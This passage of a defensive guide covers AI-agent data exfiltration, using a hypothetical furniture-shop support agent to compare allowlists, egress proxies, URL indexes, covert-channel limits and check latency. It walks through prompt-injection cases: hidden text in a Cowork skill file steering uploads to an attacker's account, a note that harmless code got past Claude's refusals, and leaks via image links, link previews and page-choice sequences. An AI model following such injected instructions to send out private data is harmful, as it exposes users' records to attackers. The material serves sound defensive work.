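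But the shop's agent has to reach some destinations to do its work, and the list alone doesn't limit what the agent does there.

### Lists of hosts, recipients and accounts

A proxy or the network's own rules usually enforce the list of approved hosts. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, in which Kubernetes blocks and logs any connection to an unlisted destination. Each type of agent has its own list. Research and development agents can contact the model provider, GitHub and the project tracker Linear. Agents that help run the company's systems can contact the model provider, Slack and Telegram. An attacker who takes over a research agent therefore can't use it to post to Slack.

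Claude Code's list of allowed domains doesn't restrict its web-fetching tool, which follows separate permission rules. But Anthropic notes that a rule allowing the tool to fetch from a domain also lets sandboxed commands reach that domain. If a developer permanently approves a documentation site so that the agent can read it, a shell command can then post files to it.

Lists of approved email recipients have to be applied elsewhere, because every email goes through the same mail provider. Either the guardrail layer, as in rule 2 of the shop's policy, or the email tool can apply one. The shop should build a separate list for each ticket, containing only the customer and the contacts that the ticket requires. If the list contained every customer, a typo that produced another customer's address would pass.

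An account list restricts whose account on a service may receive the data. The service itself usually has to enforce it. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes one for business customers:

1. The company's network proxy adds a header to every request to Claude, naming the organisations whose accounts the company has approved.
2. Anthropic checks which organisation the request's login or API key belongs to.
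3. If that organisation isn't in the header, Anthropic refuses the request.

The proxy needs TLS inspection to add the header. Anthropic tells companies to have the proxy overwrite any existing copy of the header, since a program could otherwise supply its own list. OpenAI offers a similar header that restricts which ChatGPT workspaces people can use. If a service had no such header, the shop would have to check the credentials in each request itself.

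For the shop's four calls, the lists would give these results:

| Call | List of hosts | List of recipients or accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A, email to a mistyped address | Allows it, because the agent needs the mail provider | The recipient list refuses it |
| B, address in a URL | Refuses it, unless the shop has approved the lookup site | Doesn't apply, because the agent isn't logged in to the site |
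| C, name in a filename | Allows it, if the agent is meant to report damage there | Allows it, because the agent uses the shop's own account |
| D, log containing an API key | Refuses it, unless the shop has approved the debugging service | Doesn't apply, because the service accepts uploads from anyone |

Call C passes because its destination is correct.

### The upload to an approved domain

Claude Cowork had an allowlist that blocked almost all domains for the code it ran in its virtual machine. One exception was `api.anthropic.com`, because the product has to contact Anthropic's API, the interface through which software uses Claude. But all of Anthropic's API customers use that domain, and the API key in a request determines which account the request goes to. The domain also offers the Files API, which stores uploaded files in that account.

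In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use this:

1. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user uploads a Word file that appears to be a "skill", a set of instructions for a particular kind of task. It also contains a prompt injection in white one-point text on a white background.
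3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill.
4. The hidden text tells the agent to upload the largest file it can find to the Files API with curl, and supplies the attacker's API key.
5. The egress proxy compares `api.anthropic.com` with its list and lets the request through.
6. The file arrives in the attacker's account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

The file in the demonstration was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers, and no step required a person's approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but in another test the more resistant Opus 4.5 sent customer records out the same way.

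The proxy had followed its rule correctly. Anthropic had approved the domain because Cowork needed some of its functions, but the list could not separate those functions from uploads to a stranger's account. Checking the logs for the theft afterwards wouldn't have helped much either. Anthropic observes that when hostile text steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call.

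In October 2025, before Cowork existed, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the same weakness to Anthropic in the tool that runs code for Claude's chat product, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. The tool's default network setting was described as allowing only package managers, which are services that supply software components, but the first domain on its list was `api.anthropic.com`. Rehberger's injection saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it through the Files API, which accepted up to 30 MB per file. An attacker could send several files.

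Claude's training only partly blocked the attack. Claude often refused the injection because the API key looked suspicious. Encoding the key didn't reliably prevent these refusals, but adding harmless code, such as a line that printed a greeting, did.

Anthropic closed the report within an hour, classing it as a model safety issue outside its programme for security flaws. Five days later, it confirmed that such reports were in scope and that closing this one had been a mistake. Rehberger had suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. According to PromptArmor, the weakness was still there when Cowork came out.

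### The fix and what it changed

Anthropic's fix for Cowork resembles Rehberger's suggestion. A proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that session. It rejects a request with the attacker's key, even though the domain is still on the list.

The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Otherwise, an agent could send a permitted request to the API and have the API connect to a forbidden address.

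Anthropic couldn't make this check on its own servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's software, so a request with someone else's valid key would look like a normal login. The virtual machine is the only place where the request can be tied to a particular Cowork session and checked for that session's token.

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that approving a domain gives the agent every function reachable through it. Approving `api.anthropic.com` had therefore allowed the agent to upload files to any Anthropic account.

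An account list would probably also have blocked the upload on a company network that used Tenant Restrictions, because the attacker's organisation wouldn't have been in the header. It wouldn't have protected someone using Cowork at home.

The connection to the model provider is hard to restrict because the agent can't work without it. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attestation is All You Need* that an agent on a shared scientific computer, where an attacker can hide instructions in data files, can send sensitive data out inside its requests to the model. The connection is encrypted, approved and normally busy, so neither a destination check nor a conventional scanner is likely to detect this. For an operator who accepts sending data to the provider, this is a leak only if the request goes to someone else's account, as it did in the Cowork attack.

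Li and colleagues' system checks the agent's behaviour on the computer instead of the contents of its traffic. It compares a profile written for the task with the files the agent opens, the hosts it contacts and the amount of data it sends. This comparison alone detected 75% of the attacks in their tests, and adding patterns for known injections raised this to 100%. The tests covered only four types of attack, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of how well the system would detect new types.

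### The reach of an approved service

An approved destination can also give the agent access to destinations that aren't on the list. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through an approved package service. Such a service needs internet access because it downloads software components for machines that have none.

The same problem could arise at the furniture shop. Suppose the agent is allowed to contact an internal service that makes return labels, and that service can load a logo from any URL. The agent could then send Marlow's address to any site on the internet by putting it in the logo's URL. The agent's own proxy would record only a connection to the label service.

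GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends four measures for package services, and most of them apply to any service on an agent's list:

- Block the routes that the agent never uses. A program that only downloads packages doesn't need the service's administration pages, its settings or the function that renews access tokens.
- Limit the service's own outbound connections. A package service should reach only the registries it downloads from, and the shop's label service should reach only the place where the logo is.
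- Watch the service's traffic. Normal use consists of short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed, so the operator can set alerts for connections that stay open, large amounts of outgoing data, repeated requests for packages that don't exist and any call to an administration route.
- If an untrusted program can reach an internal service, protect that service as though it were exposed to the internet.

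Limiting the service's own connections helps most against leaks, because it still works if an attacker finds an unknown flaw in the service. Monitoring would probably miss a single home address in a URL.

### Entries that cover more than their name suggests

A link to an approved site can redirect the agent somewhere else. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that checking only the first domain would miss the real destination. A guardrail that reads the URL in a tool call has this problem. An egress proxy can catch the redirect, because following it requires a connection to the new host, and the proxy can check that host against the list. A tool whose traffic doesn't pass through the proxy would have to check redirects itself.

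OpenAI found lists of well-known sites too rigid for general browsing because they can produce frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them. ChatGPT instead checks whether a page's exact URL is already public.

Many approved sites also host material from anyone who signs up. PromptArmor gives several examples of entries that companies add for good reasons:

| Entry | Why a company adds it | How data can leave through it |
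|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | To install software packages | The agent publishes the data in a package that the attacker can open |
| `github.com` | To download code | The agent uploads the data to a public repository |
| `docs.google.com` | To read the company's documents | The agent requests a link to the attacker's Google Form, with the data already filled in |
| `*.amazonaws.com` | To reach the company's own cloud storage | The agent uploads the data to the attacker's storage on the same parent domain |

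An attacker can also place further instructions on an approved site such as GitHub for an agent that has already read a hostile text.

The last entry is a wildcard, with the asterisk standing for any subdomain. Anyone can open an Amazon cloud account and create storage at a matching address. PromptArmor recommends listing the company's exact host instead. Wildcards can also behave differently in different tools. In Claude Code, a rule for `example.*` lets the web-fetching tool use any matching domain but has no effect on shell commands, so a test with curl wouldn't reveal how much the rule permits.

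Network rules can also become outdated, because they often use IP addresses while the operator approves names. Large websites run behind content delivery networks, groups of servers that answer for many sites, and their addresses change. Maiti points out that the operator has to keep updating the rules or use software that follows the changes. An outdated rule can block legitimate work or permit a server that now belongs to someone else.

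A proxy that works with names avoids that upkeep, but whoever controls a name can point it at a new address, including one inside the operator's own network. Claude Code's proxy therefore looks up an approved name and refuses the connection if it leads only to local addresses, such as the one where cloud machines can request their credentials. Before Anthropic added this check in a recent version, the proxy connected to whatever address the name pointed to. The check still allows private company addresses, because some companies approve internal sites.

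Shared servers can also let a program name an approved host and reach a different one. Anthropic warns of this weakness in proxies that don't decrypt traffic. In a technique called domain fronting, the program names the approved host when it opens the encrypted connection, then requests another site inside it. If one content delivery network serves both sites, it may answer the hidden request.

### Writing a narrower entry

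An operator can close many of these gaps by approving a particular action at a host. The shop's agent needs the manufacturer's issue tracker to report broken furniture. A broad entry for it might be:

```
allow *.tracker.example
```

A narrow entry would specify much more:

```
allow host:     api.tracker.example, port 443
      method:   POST
      path:     /projects/dining-tables/issues
      account:  the shop's token, which the proxy adds
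                (refuse a request that already contains a key)
```

If an entry approves the issue tracker's whole domain, the agent could upload a file to any project, delete old reports, use an attacker's key or contact any customer site hosted under that domain. A narrower entry can name the exact host, which rules out the customer sites, and a method and path that only let the agent create reports in one project. It can also name the approved account, which blocks uploads made with an attacker's key, like the one that worked against Cowork. The proxy has to simplify the path before comparing it, because a path containing `..` can start in the approved project and lead to another.

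The narrow entry still allows call C. The agent uses the right account to create a report in the right project, but the photograph's filename contains Marlow's name. An attacker could also tell the agent to put her whole record in a report, then read it on the public tracker without an account. No restriction on the destination can prevent this while the destination is public, so the shop needs to check the content of reports or use a private project.

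The proxy can apply these conditions only if it can read the request, which means using TLS inspection or having the agent send its requests to the proxy unencrypted. The shop also has to update the entry when the tracker changes its paths. That is manageable for an agent that uses five services, but much harder for one that browses the web.

OpenAI provides a simpler form of narrowing for the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent. *Agent internet access* explains that a developer can start with an empty list, a preset list of common software sources or no domain restrictions, and can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, methods that normally only retrieve information. The method limit should stop an agent from publishing a package, which requires a method that writes data, but it wouldn't stop the Google Forms route, which needs only a GET request.

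Claude Code can also allow a destination temporarily. In auto mode with the sandbox on, the agent lists the extra hosts that a shell command needs, and the classifier reviews the command and its hosts together. If the classifier approves, only that command can reach those hosts, and only while it runs. The list doesn't grow with every exception, but a model-based check now decides which extra hosts to allow. An administrator can prevent this by locking the list.

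### Lockdown Mode

The most restrictive approach is to remove nearly every outside destination, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does for ChatGPT. It became available to organisations in February 2026 and to personal accounts in June. OpenAI intended it for people at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams, and doesn't consider it necessary for most users (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026).

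The setting turns features off with fixed rules, so a prompt injection can't get past them by persuading the model. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages. If hostile text gets it to request a URL containing private data, the request stays inside OpenAI's network and never reaches the attacker's site. The drawback is that some pages are out of date or missing.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the other restrictions. ChatGPT can't use deep research, which investigates a question across many websites, or agent mode, in which it carries out tasks by itself. It can't download files for analysis, and users can't give network access to code made in Canvas, its editing workspace. It may not show images from the web.

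With Lockdown Mode on, users can still upload files, generate images, share conversations and use ChatGPT's memory. They can also turn it off for a single chat. Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access.

Connected apps are the largest exception for organisations. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live connections to outside services and any changes in apps that conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action:

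- Reading from a trusted app is less likely to send data to an attacker, but it can bring sensitive data into the conversation.
- Writing to a trusted app is riskier, and administrators should allow it only if they are confident that people they trust are the only ones who can see the result.
- OpenAI advises against enabling write actions when many people, or unknown people, could see the result. It also advises against any use of untrusted apps.

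By these standards, the furniture shop shouldn't let its agent post to the public issue tracker at all. Email is harder to classify because who sees the message depends on the recipient the agent chooses.

OpenAI says Lockdown Mode substantially reduces the risk of exfiltration but doesn't guarantee that it won't happen. Data could still leave through an enabled app, an unforeseen combination of features or an undiscovered technique. Prompt injections can still reach the model through a stored web page or an uploaded file and make its answers wrong. A support agent under similar restrictions could read an old copy of the courier's website, but it couldn't arrange a collection by email unless the shop enabled sending. Enabling it would reopen the route that call A takes.

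## Which checks cover URLs, filenames and other unusual ways out?

Lockdown Mode uses stored copies of web pages because any request for a live page, such as the one in call B, gives the site the text of the URL. Websites also commonly log the URLs they receive, as OpenAI points out, so Marlow's address may stay in a log long after the agent has finished. Pulse Security's *Sensitive data in URLs* describes how security products collect and share URLs, and recommends designing applications that remain secure even when a URL leaks.

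A read-only tool can therefore still send data to any site it can reach. Marlow's address could also leave in an image link, a search query or a filename, and the agent may not have to fetch anything.

### What triggers each transfer

Many chat applications display answers written in Markdown, a formatting language that can embed an image by its URL. The reader's browser requests that URL to show the image. If hostile text has caused the model to add private data to the URL, the data leaves as soon as the answer appears, without a tool call or a click. Rehberger reported this weakness to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat in May 2023 with a Content-Security-Policy header, which restricts what the browser can load.

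Similar flaws have kept appearing. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* lists two:

- EchoLeak (2025) used reference-style Markdown, which gives an image's address separately from the image itself.
- SearchLeak (2026) exploited a timing flaw in how an application displayed HTML while the answer was still arriving.

A list of permitted image hosts doesn't stop a leak when an approved server fetches the image on the browser's behalf. Even so, trackr.live argues for checking image fetches, because attackers can word an injection in endless ways but an application needs images from only a few hosts.

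Link previews can also leak data without a click. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app requests the page to show its title and a picture. If the shop's staff talk to the agent through such an app, a steered agent can reply with a link that contains Marlow's address, and the app will send the address to the linked server when it requests the page. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, an agent that people can message through chat apps, was exposed by default on Telegram. Setting `linkPreview` to false in its configuration stopped the leak. For Slack, Willison (2024) repeats Rehberger's advice to set `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false whenever an agent posts a message. With previews off, the data can still leak if someone clicks the link.

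Search queries go to the search provider. If the agent searches for "Ines Marlow 14 Alder Row missed delivery", the provider receives her name and address. This is a leak unless the shop has accepted how that provider handles queries. Rule 4 of the shop's policy checks only `fetch_url`, so it wouldn't stop this search.

Filenames, branch names and commit messages can reveal private data alongside the content an agent is sending. Call C, for example, uploads a picture of a table but also sends Marlow's name. A coding agent repairing the refund software might put its changes on a branch (a separate line of work) called `refund-ines-marlow` and describe her case in the commit message that explains them. Pushing the branch to a public repository publishes both, even if the code contains nothing private. Photographs can also have hidden fields, and many phones use them to record where a picture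 was taken, so the upload in call C could include the coordinates of Marlow's home.

Hostname lookups can leak data before any connection begins. To reach a site, a program asks a DNS server for the hostname's IP address. A lookup for `14-alder-row.attacker.example` reaches the name server for `attacker.example`, which the attacker runs. DNS normally uses UDP, so firewall rules written for web traffic can miss it.

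Some programs send their developer an error report when they crash, without any action by the agent. The report can include file paths, the command that started the program and the values it was using. If the refund software does this, a failed refund could send out the API key even if the agent never ran the command in call D.

These channels also differ in where the request starts. The reader's browser loads an image, and the chat company's servers usually fetch a preview, so neither request has to pass through the shop's proxy. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, connected to a Gmail account, read an email with instructions in tiny or white-on-white text and sent inbox data to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's cloud, so no defence on the user's network could detect it.

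### OpenAI's index of public URLs

From December 2023, ChatGPT had a check called `url_safe` that decided whether it could load a link or image. Researchers found that it trusted some sites too broadly. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* reports that it accepted any subdomain of `google.com`, and any path or query on `openai.com`. Tenable found that it always allowed `bing.com` links, and got past the check to reach any website. Embrace The Red reports that the macOS and iOS apps didn't apply the check for a time.

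OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. It explained the new design in January 2026, in its post on link safety and in a paper, "Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents". The design works as follows:

1. A crawler explores the public web, as a search engine's does, and records the URLs it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to fetch a URL automatically, ChatGPT looks for that exact URL in the crawler's index.
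3. If the URL is there, the agent can load it.
4. If it isn't, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the link and explains that it may share information from the conversation.

The idea is that a URL created before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it. Rehberger believes ChatGPT also treats a URL the user typed as safe for the rest of that chat.

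In March 2026, OpenAI described a wider mechanism, Safe Url, which is meant to detect when ChatGPT would pass something it learned in a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers bookmarks and page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches by Deep Research.

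A list of reputable sites approves every URL that anyone can write under a listed domain. The index approves URLs individually, so it can block a suspicious URL on a famous site and allow a harmless one on an obscure site.

| URL | List of reputable sites | Index of public URLs |
|---|---|---|
| A Google Form with Marlow's address already filled in | Allows it, because the domain is reputable | Stops it, because no crawler has seen that exact URL |
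| A link on a reputable site that redirects to an attacker, with her address in the query | Allows it, if the check looks only at the first domain | Stops it, for the same reason |
| A repair guide on a small furniture blog | Refuses it or shows a warning | Allows it, if the crawler has found the page |
| An attacker's own page, already in the index | Refuses it | Allows it, but the attacker learns only that the agent requested that page |

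Redirects can't add private data by themselves. The site that redirects the agent receives only what was in the request, so any private data has to be in the first URL, and the index won't contain that URL.

The index also blocks some legitimate requests. Marlow's delivery-tracking page has its own URL that no crawler should have found, so the delivery lookup in call B would fail even if the shop wanted it. A warning is little use when an agent runs unattended. The shop could instead provide a separate lookup tool, run by a company whose handling of addresses it accepts, and apply the index to all other fetches.

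OpenAI claims only that the design prevents quiet leaks through the URL itself. A page in the index can still contain false information or hostile instructions. Rehberger also warns that a good safeguard doesn't help if a product's developers don't know to use it, as with the earlier check.

### How much can a choice of pages reveal?

An agent that can fetch only public URLs can still leak data through which ones it fetches, because whoever runs the pages can see the requests. Rehberger described this attack in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that it still works. The attacker needs one indexed page for each letter and digit, and a moderately sized blog already has enough. Hostile text then assigns a character to each page, and the agent spells out a secret by visiting the pages in order.

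Anthropic's web-fetching tool has a different rule with a similar weakness. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the tool can fetch only URLs that are already in the conversation, not ones Claude has made up. When Anthropic published that documentation, the allowed URLs included links on pages the tool had fetched. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul exploited this in July with a site that told visiting AI agents they had to identify their user by following links one letter at a time, with each page offering the next set of letters. Claude gave away the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to notice. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had fetched.

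The amount that such choices can reveal has an upper limit. Picking one of N options conveys at most log₂ N bits, and *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, notes that this holds no matter how much the agent read before picking. An agent that makes k fetches, each from N permitted pages, therefore reveals at most

k × log₂ N bits

through its choice of pages.

| Pages the attacker can tell apart (N) | Fetches (k) | Most that the choices can reveal |
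|---|---|---|
| 26, one for each letter | 10 | 47 bits |
| 1,000 | 2 | 20 bits |
| 1,000 | 20 | 199 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 399 bits |

Two fetches, each chosen from 1,000 pages, can therefore reveal about 20 bits, the equivalent of twenty yes-or-no answers, which is enough to identify one address in a million. A random key of 40 letters and digits has about 238 bits. Twenty such fetches can carry only about 199, so an attacker would still have to guess among roughly 500 billion keys. By comparison, Anthropic's tool accepts URLs of up to 250 characters. If an agent could freely choose 200 of those characters from 64 possibilities each, a single fetch could carry 1,200 bits.

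Increasing N is an inefficient way for an attacker to get more data out. Going from 1,000 pages to a million only doubles the limit, and the operator can undo that by halving the number of fetches. Anthropic's tool can cap fetches with `max_uses`, but the setting has no default and applies to each request separately, so the shop would have to keep its own count for the whole ticket.

Rehberger proposes two further limits. The agent could cache each page for a few minutes, so that fetching it again sends no request, or it could be barred from visiting the same URL twice in a session. With one page per character, an attacker could then receive each character only once. "14 Alder Row" would arrive as `14ALDEROW`, which isn't hard to correct, and "Ines Marlow" would arrive complete because its ten letters are all different. With 36 pages, the ban on repeat visits limits a session to 138 bits.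 With 1,000 pages, it removes less than one of the 199 bits. An attacker can also make several pages for each letter, so that letters can repeat.

The ban on repeats works better with the index than by itself. Every step in Paul's attack led to a new URL, so the ban alone would have changed nothing. Under OpenAI's rule, the same attack would work only if the crawler had already found a page for every possible sequence of letters, and there are about 141 trillion sequences of ten. The attacker would have to go back to reusing a small set of pages, which the ban restricts.

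*L3M* suggests reducing the number of choices by splitting the work between two agents. One works on the public web without any private data and returns a menu of options. The other has the private data and only picks from the menu. With 256 options, its answer carries at most eight bits.

The formula doesn't count other signals, such as how long the agent waits between fetches. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these signals using a page with four links. When an agent responded, an observer could identify its private topic 93.8% of the time from the link it chose and 58.6% from its timing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

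Liang and colleagues then used a series of such choices to reconstruct what users had asked. Their reconstructions scored 0.89 out of 1 for the concepts in a question. Four existing defences, including FIDES, lowered the score by at most 0.03, because the agent sends no private text for them to find. The researchers had planted their link on pages that they knew the agents visited early, so a real attacker would have fewer opportunities. The researchers' own defence, which fetches a fixed number of pages regardless of the private data and makes the choice locally, cut the score to 0.39.

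### Filenames, search queries and other text fields

Limiting URLs doesn't stop a customer's name from leaking in a filename or branch name. These fields usually go to approved destinations, and their text looks ordinary. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, points out that allowlists and secret scanners can both miss data hidden in a harmless-looking message to a permitted recipient. Data can be hidden in invisible characters, extra spaces or the order of fields in a structured request.

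The shop should therefore apply its content rules to every text field in a call, including those that seem to be only labels. The shop's guardrail already decodes text before searching it. Metere's system also deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and puts fields in a standard order. Without the deletion, an invisible character in the middle of "Marlow" would be enough to hide the name.

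Searching still fails when the agent describes a customer without naming her, or splits a secret across several requests. It's safer not to let the agent write the field. If the guardrail names every upload after the ticket, such as `ticket-4471-1.jpg`, the agent can't put anything in the name. When the agent needs some choice, the shop can offer a fixed set of labels, such as "front", "leg" and "packaging". As with page choices, a choice from four labels carries at most two bits.

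Some fields, such as commit messages and search queries, need free text because their contents have to be specific. A length limit keeps an agent from copying out a whole record, but it doesn't protect short values. Twenty characters drawn from lower-case letters, digits and hyphens can carry 104 bits, and the address `14-alder-row` takes only twelve characters.

These rules could replace rules 4 and 5 in the shop's policy. They leave out `send_email`, because the agent has to put personal details in emails and rules 2 and 3 already cover them.

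```
for each call, other than send_email, that reaches outside the shop:
    filename or branch name:  REPLACE with the ticket number and a counter
    photograph:               REMOVE location and other hidden fields
    message to a chat app:    turn link previews off
    URL to fetch:             REFUSE if it isn't in a public index,
                              or after 20 fetches on this ticket
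    search query:             REFUSE if longer than 100 characters

    in every remaining text field:
        decode the text, delete invisible characters,
        and replace look-alike letters
        if it contains the customer's details: REFUSE
```

Metere also gives each destination a budget for suspicious content. Base64 text, for example, uses six bits per character. When the budget runs out, the system delays or cancels further suspicious messages. Ordinary prose doesn't use the budget in the same way, so the search for customer details would have to catch a home address written in plain words.

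For pictures, the system slightly reduces the number of colours, which destroys data hidden in tiny variations between pixels. A delivery label that a person could read in Marlow's photograph would remain readable. Metere, who works for Enclawed, the company behind the system, tested it with 15 hiding methods. The system removed all the hidden data for every method except one, which encodes the message in the average brightness of successive images. Metere doesn't claim that the system stops every leak, because an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

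### Coverage by channel

Instructions to the model can apply to any channel, but the wording matters. In tests reported in *The Framing Gap* (2026), injected text got a model to leak a confidential value in 31.9% of trials. A rule against revealing the value "in any form" reduced this to zero. With a rule that listed specific behaviours without that phrase, the leak rate was 48.8%. "Never put customer data in a URL" is a narrower rule of this kind that doesn't mention filenames, search queries or image links.

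In the table, "yes" means the check stops the leak if the operator has set it up as described. "Partly" means it stops some versions, which are given in the reason. The proxy column assumes TLS inspection.

| Channel | Model's instructions | Guardrail layer | Egress proxy | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a mistyped address (call A) | No: nothing in the context marks the typo | Partly: it can remove details that the courier doesn't need, but the rest still goes to a stranger | No: the content would be the same if the address were right | Yes, with a list of recipients for each ticket |
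| URL path or query (call B) | Partly: the model writes the URL and can apply the rule, but may not | Yes, if it accepts only URLs in a public index | Partly: it can search for known customer details, but only in requests from the shop's network | Yes, unless the site is approved |
| Image in an answer | Partly: a rule against leaks "in any form" covers it, if the model obeys | No, unless it also reads replies, because there is no tool call | No: the request normally comes from the reader's browser | Yes, if the application restricts image hosts and none of them fetches from other sites |
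| Link preview | Partly: the model may not know that the app will fetch the link | Yes, if posting is a tool call, because it can turn previews off | No: the chat company's servers make the request | Partly: it has to cover links inside messages as well as the chat service |
| Search query | Partly: the model can leave out names but may think they will help | Partly: it finds known details but can miss a description | Partly: as for the guardrail, and only for searches that start on the shop's network | No: the search provider is approved |
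| Filename (call C) | Partly: the model can rename the file if it notices the problem | Yes: it replaces the name, though not what the picture shows | Partly: it can find the customer's name, unless the upload starts on another company's server | No: the issue tracker is approved |
| Branch name or commit message | Partly: the model writes both but may treat them as internal notes | Partly: it can replace branch names but has to search messages, and a script can hide both | Partly: it can read the branch name, but git compresses commit messages | No, if the agent is meant to publish to that repository |
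| Hostname lookup | Partly: the rule reaches names that the model writes, but a program can build others | Partly: it can check names in the arguments but not ones built in a script | Yes, if it checks each name before looking it up and the firewall blocks all other lookups | Yes, on the same condition, unless a wildcard covers the attacker's name |
| Log or error report (call D) | Partly: the model can decide not to send a log, but it doesn't control automatic reports | Partly: it can hold the command but doesn't receive automatic reports | Partly: it finds keys that match a pattern or look random, but not encrypted ones in a log | Yes, unless the receiving service is approved |
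| Choice among permitted pages | Partly: the model can refuse, but each link may look like a normal step | Partly: it can limit the number of fetches, which limits the bits | Partly: it can apply the same limit to requests that pass through it | Yes, if no approved site lets the attacker see which pages the agent requests |

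## How much delay do the checks add, and what should happen when one blocks or fails?

Most of the channels in the table above need at least one check on every outbound call, and the call waits while the check runs. A rule in code takes from a few microseconds to a few milliseconds, while a model usually takes seconds.

### Measured delays

Each system's developers took these measurements themselves, on different machines, so the table is only a rough guide to how the checks compare.

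| Check | Delay | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, fixed rules | 3 microseconds per call, on average | 1,801 recorded calls, replayed on one processor thread |
| Microsoft's toolkit, fixed rules | Under 1 millisecond per call | Internal tests with typical sets of rules |
| Connection escrow, one agent | 4.3 ms per connection (median), 6.8 ms (95th percentile) | 200 connections, one after another, inside a single machine |
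| Connection escrow, 16 agents at once | 32 ms (median), 48 ms (95th percentile) | The same machine, with two processors shared by everything |
| Connection escrow, Kubernetes | 18 ms (median), 38 ms (95th percentile) | 600 connections from six pods on a one-machine cluster |
| Model-based verifier | 15.8 seconds per conversation, on average | 250 simulated airline conversations with 347 verifier calls |

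In connection escrow, Gopalakrishna's verifier spends only 24 microseconds of the 4.3 ms total applying its rules. Sending the request to the verifier and getting a signed answer takes 2.2 ms, and identifying the program that opened the connection takes 0.9 ms. These tests ran on loopback, meaning the traffic never left the machine, so a verifier on another machine would add network delay. The prototype is written in Python, and Gopalakrishna expects compiled software and a permanently open connection to the verifier to reduce the total.

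The verifier in the last row is the model-based check that Yu and colleagues designed after an existing system, PolicyGuard. Conversations took 37.1 seconds on average with the verifier and 21.3 with NOMOS's rules, the reported 74% increase. Without any guardrail, they took 20.1 seconds, so the verifier added about 85%. The gap between the verifier and the rules was wider for the slowest conversations. At the 95th percentile, conversations took 2.8 times as long with the verifier as with the rules.

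The verifier judged only calls that changed data, an average of fewer than 1.5 per conversation. If those checks account for the whole difference in time, each took about 11 seconds. This rough estimate applies to a verifier that reads the entire conversation each time, and it comes from researchers whose own system competes with that verifier.

NOMOS's rules take microseconds to run, but conversations with them lasted 1.2 seconds longer than unguarded ones. The extra time probably comes from refusals rather than the checks themselves, because after a refusal the agent has to call its model again to work out another plan.

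Some of the overhead is setup that doesn't repeat with each tool call. NOMOS uses 40 model calls to turn a written policy into rules, which cost $1.02 in total with a hosted model and nothing in fees with a local one. The operator repeats this step only when the policy changes. Starting a virtual machine adds delay only at the beginning of a session.

### A delay budget for 200 calls

Suppose the furniture shop's agent makes 200 tool calls while working through a batch of tickets, and 20 of them can send data outside. The other 180 read the shop's own systems. The budget below makes these assumptions:

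- A rule check takes 1 ms per call, the upper end of Microsoft's figure.
- A model takes 2 seconds to judge a call. This is an assumption about a small, fast model that reads only the call and a short summary.
- The rules settle 15 of the 20 outbound calls, and a model judges the remaining five.

| | A model judges every call | Rules first, then a model for unclear outbound calls |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | None | 200 × 1 ms = 0.2 seconds |
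| Model | 200 × 2 s = 400 seconds | 5 × 2 s = 10 seconds |
| Total | 6 minutes 40 seconds | About 10 seconds |
| Total if a judgement takes 11 seconds | 36 minutes 40 seconds | About 55 seconds |

If the agent takes three seconds to produce each call, the batch takes ten minutes without checks. Judging every call would make the batch take two-thirds longer, while applying rules first would add less than 2%. Holding all 20 outbound connections in escrow would add another 0.4 seconds at the Kubernetes median.

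The saving depends mostly on how many calls the rules leave undecided. If the rules settled none of the outbound calls, the model would need 40 seconds, still a tenth of the time it takes to judge every call. When the agent requests several calls together, the shop could also judge them at the same time, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of model calls it pays for.

The budget works only if the shop counts `fetch_url` and the shell as outbound tools. The remaining 180 calls can skip the model because they can't send data across the trust boundary. If the guardrail keeps taint labels, it still has to record what those calls returned, but it doesn't need the model for that.

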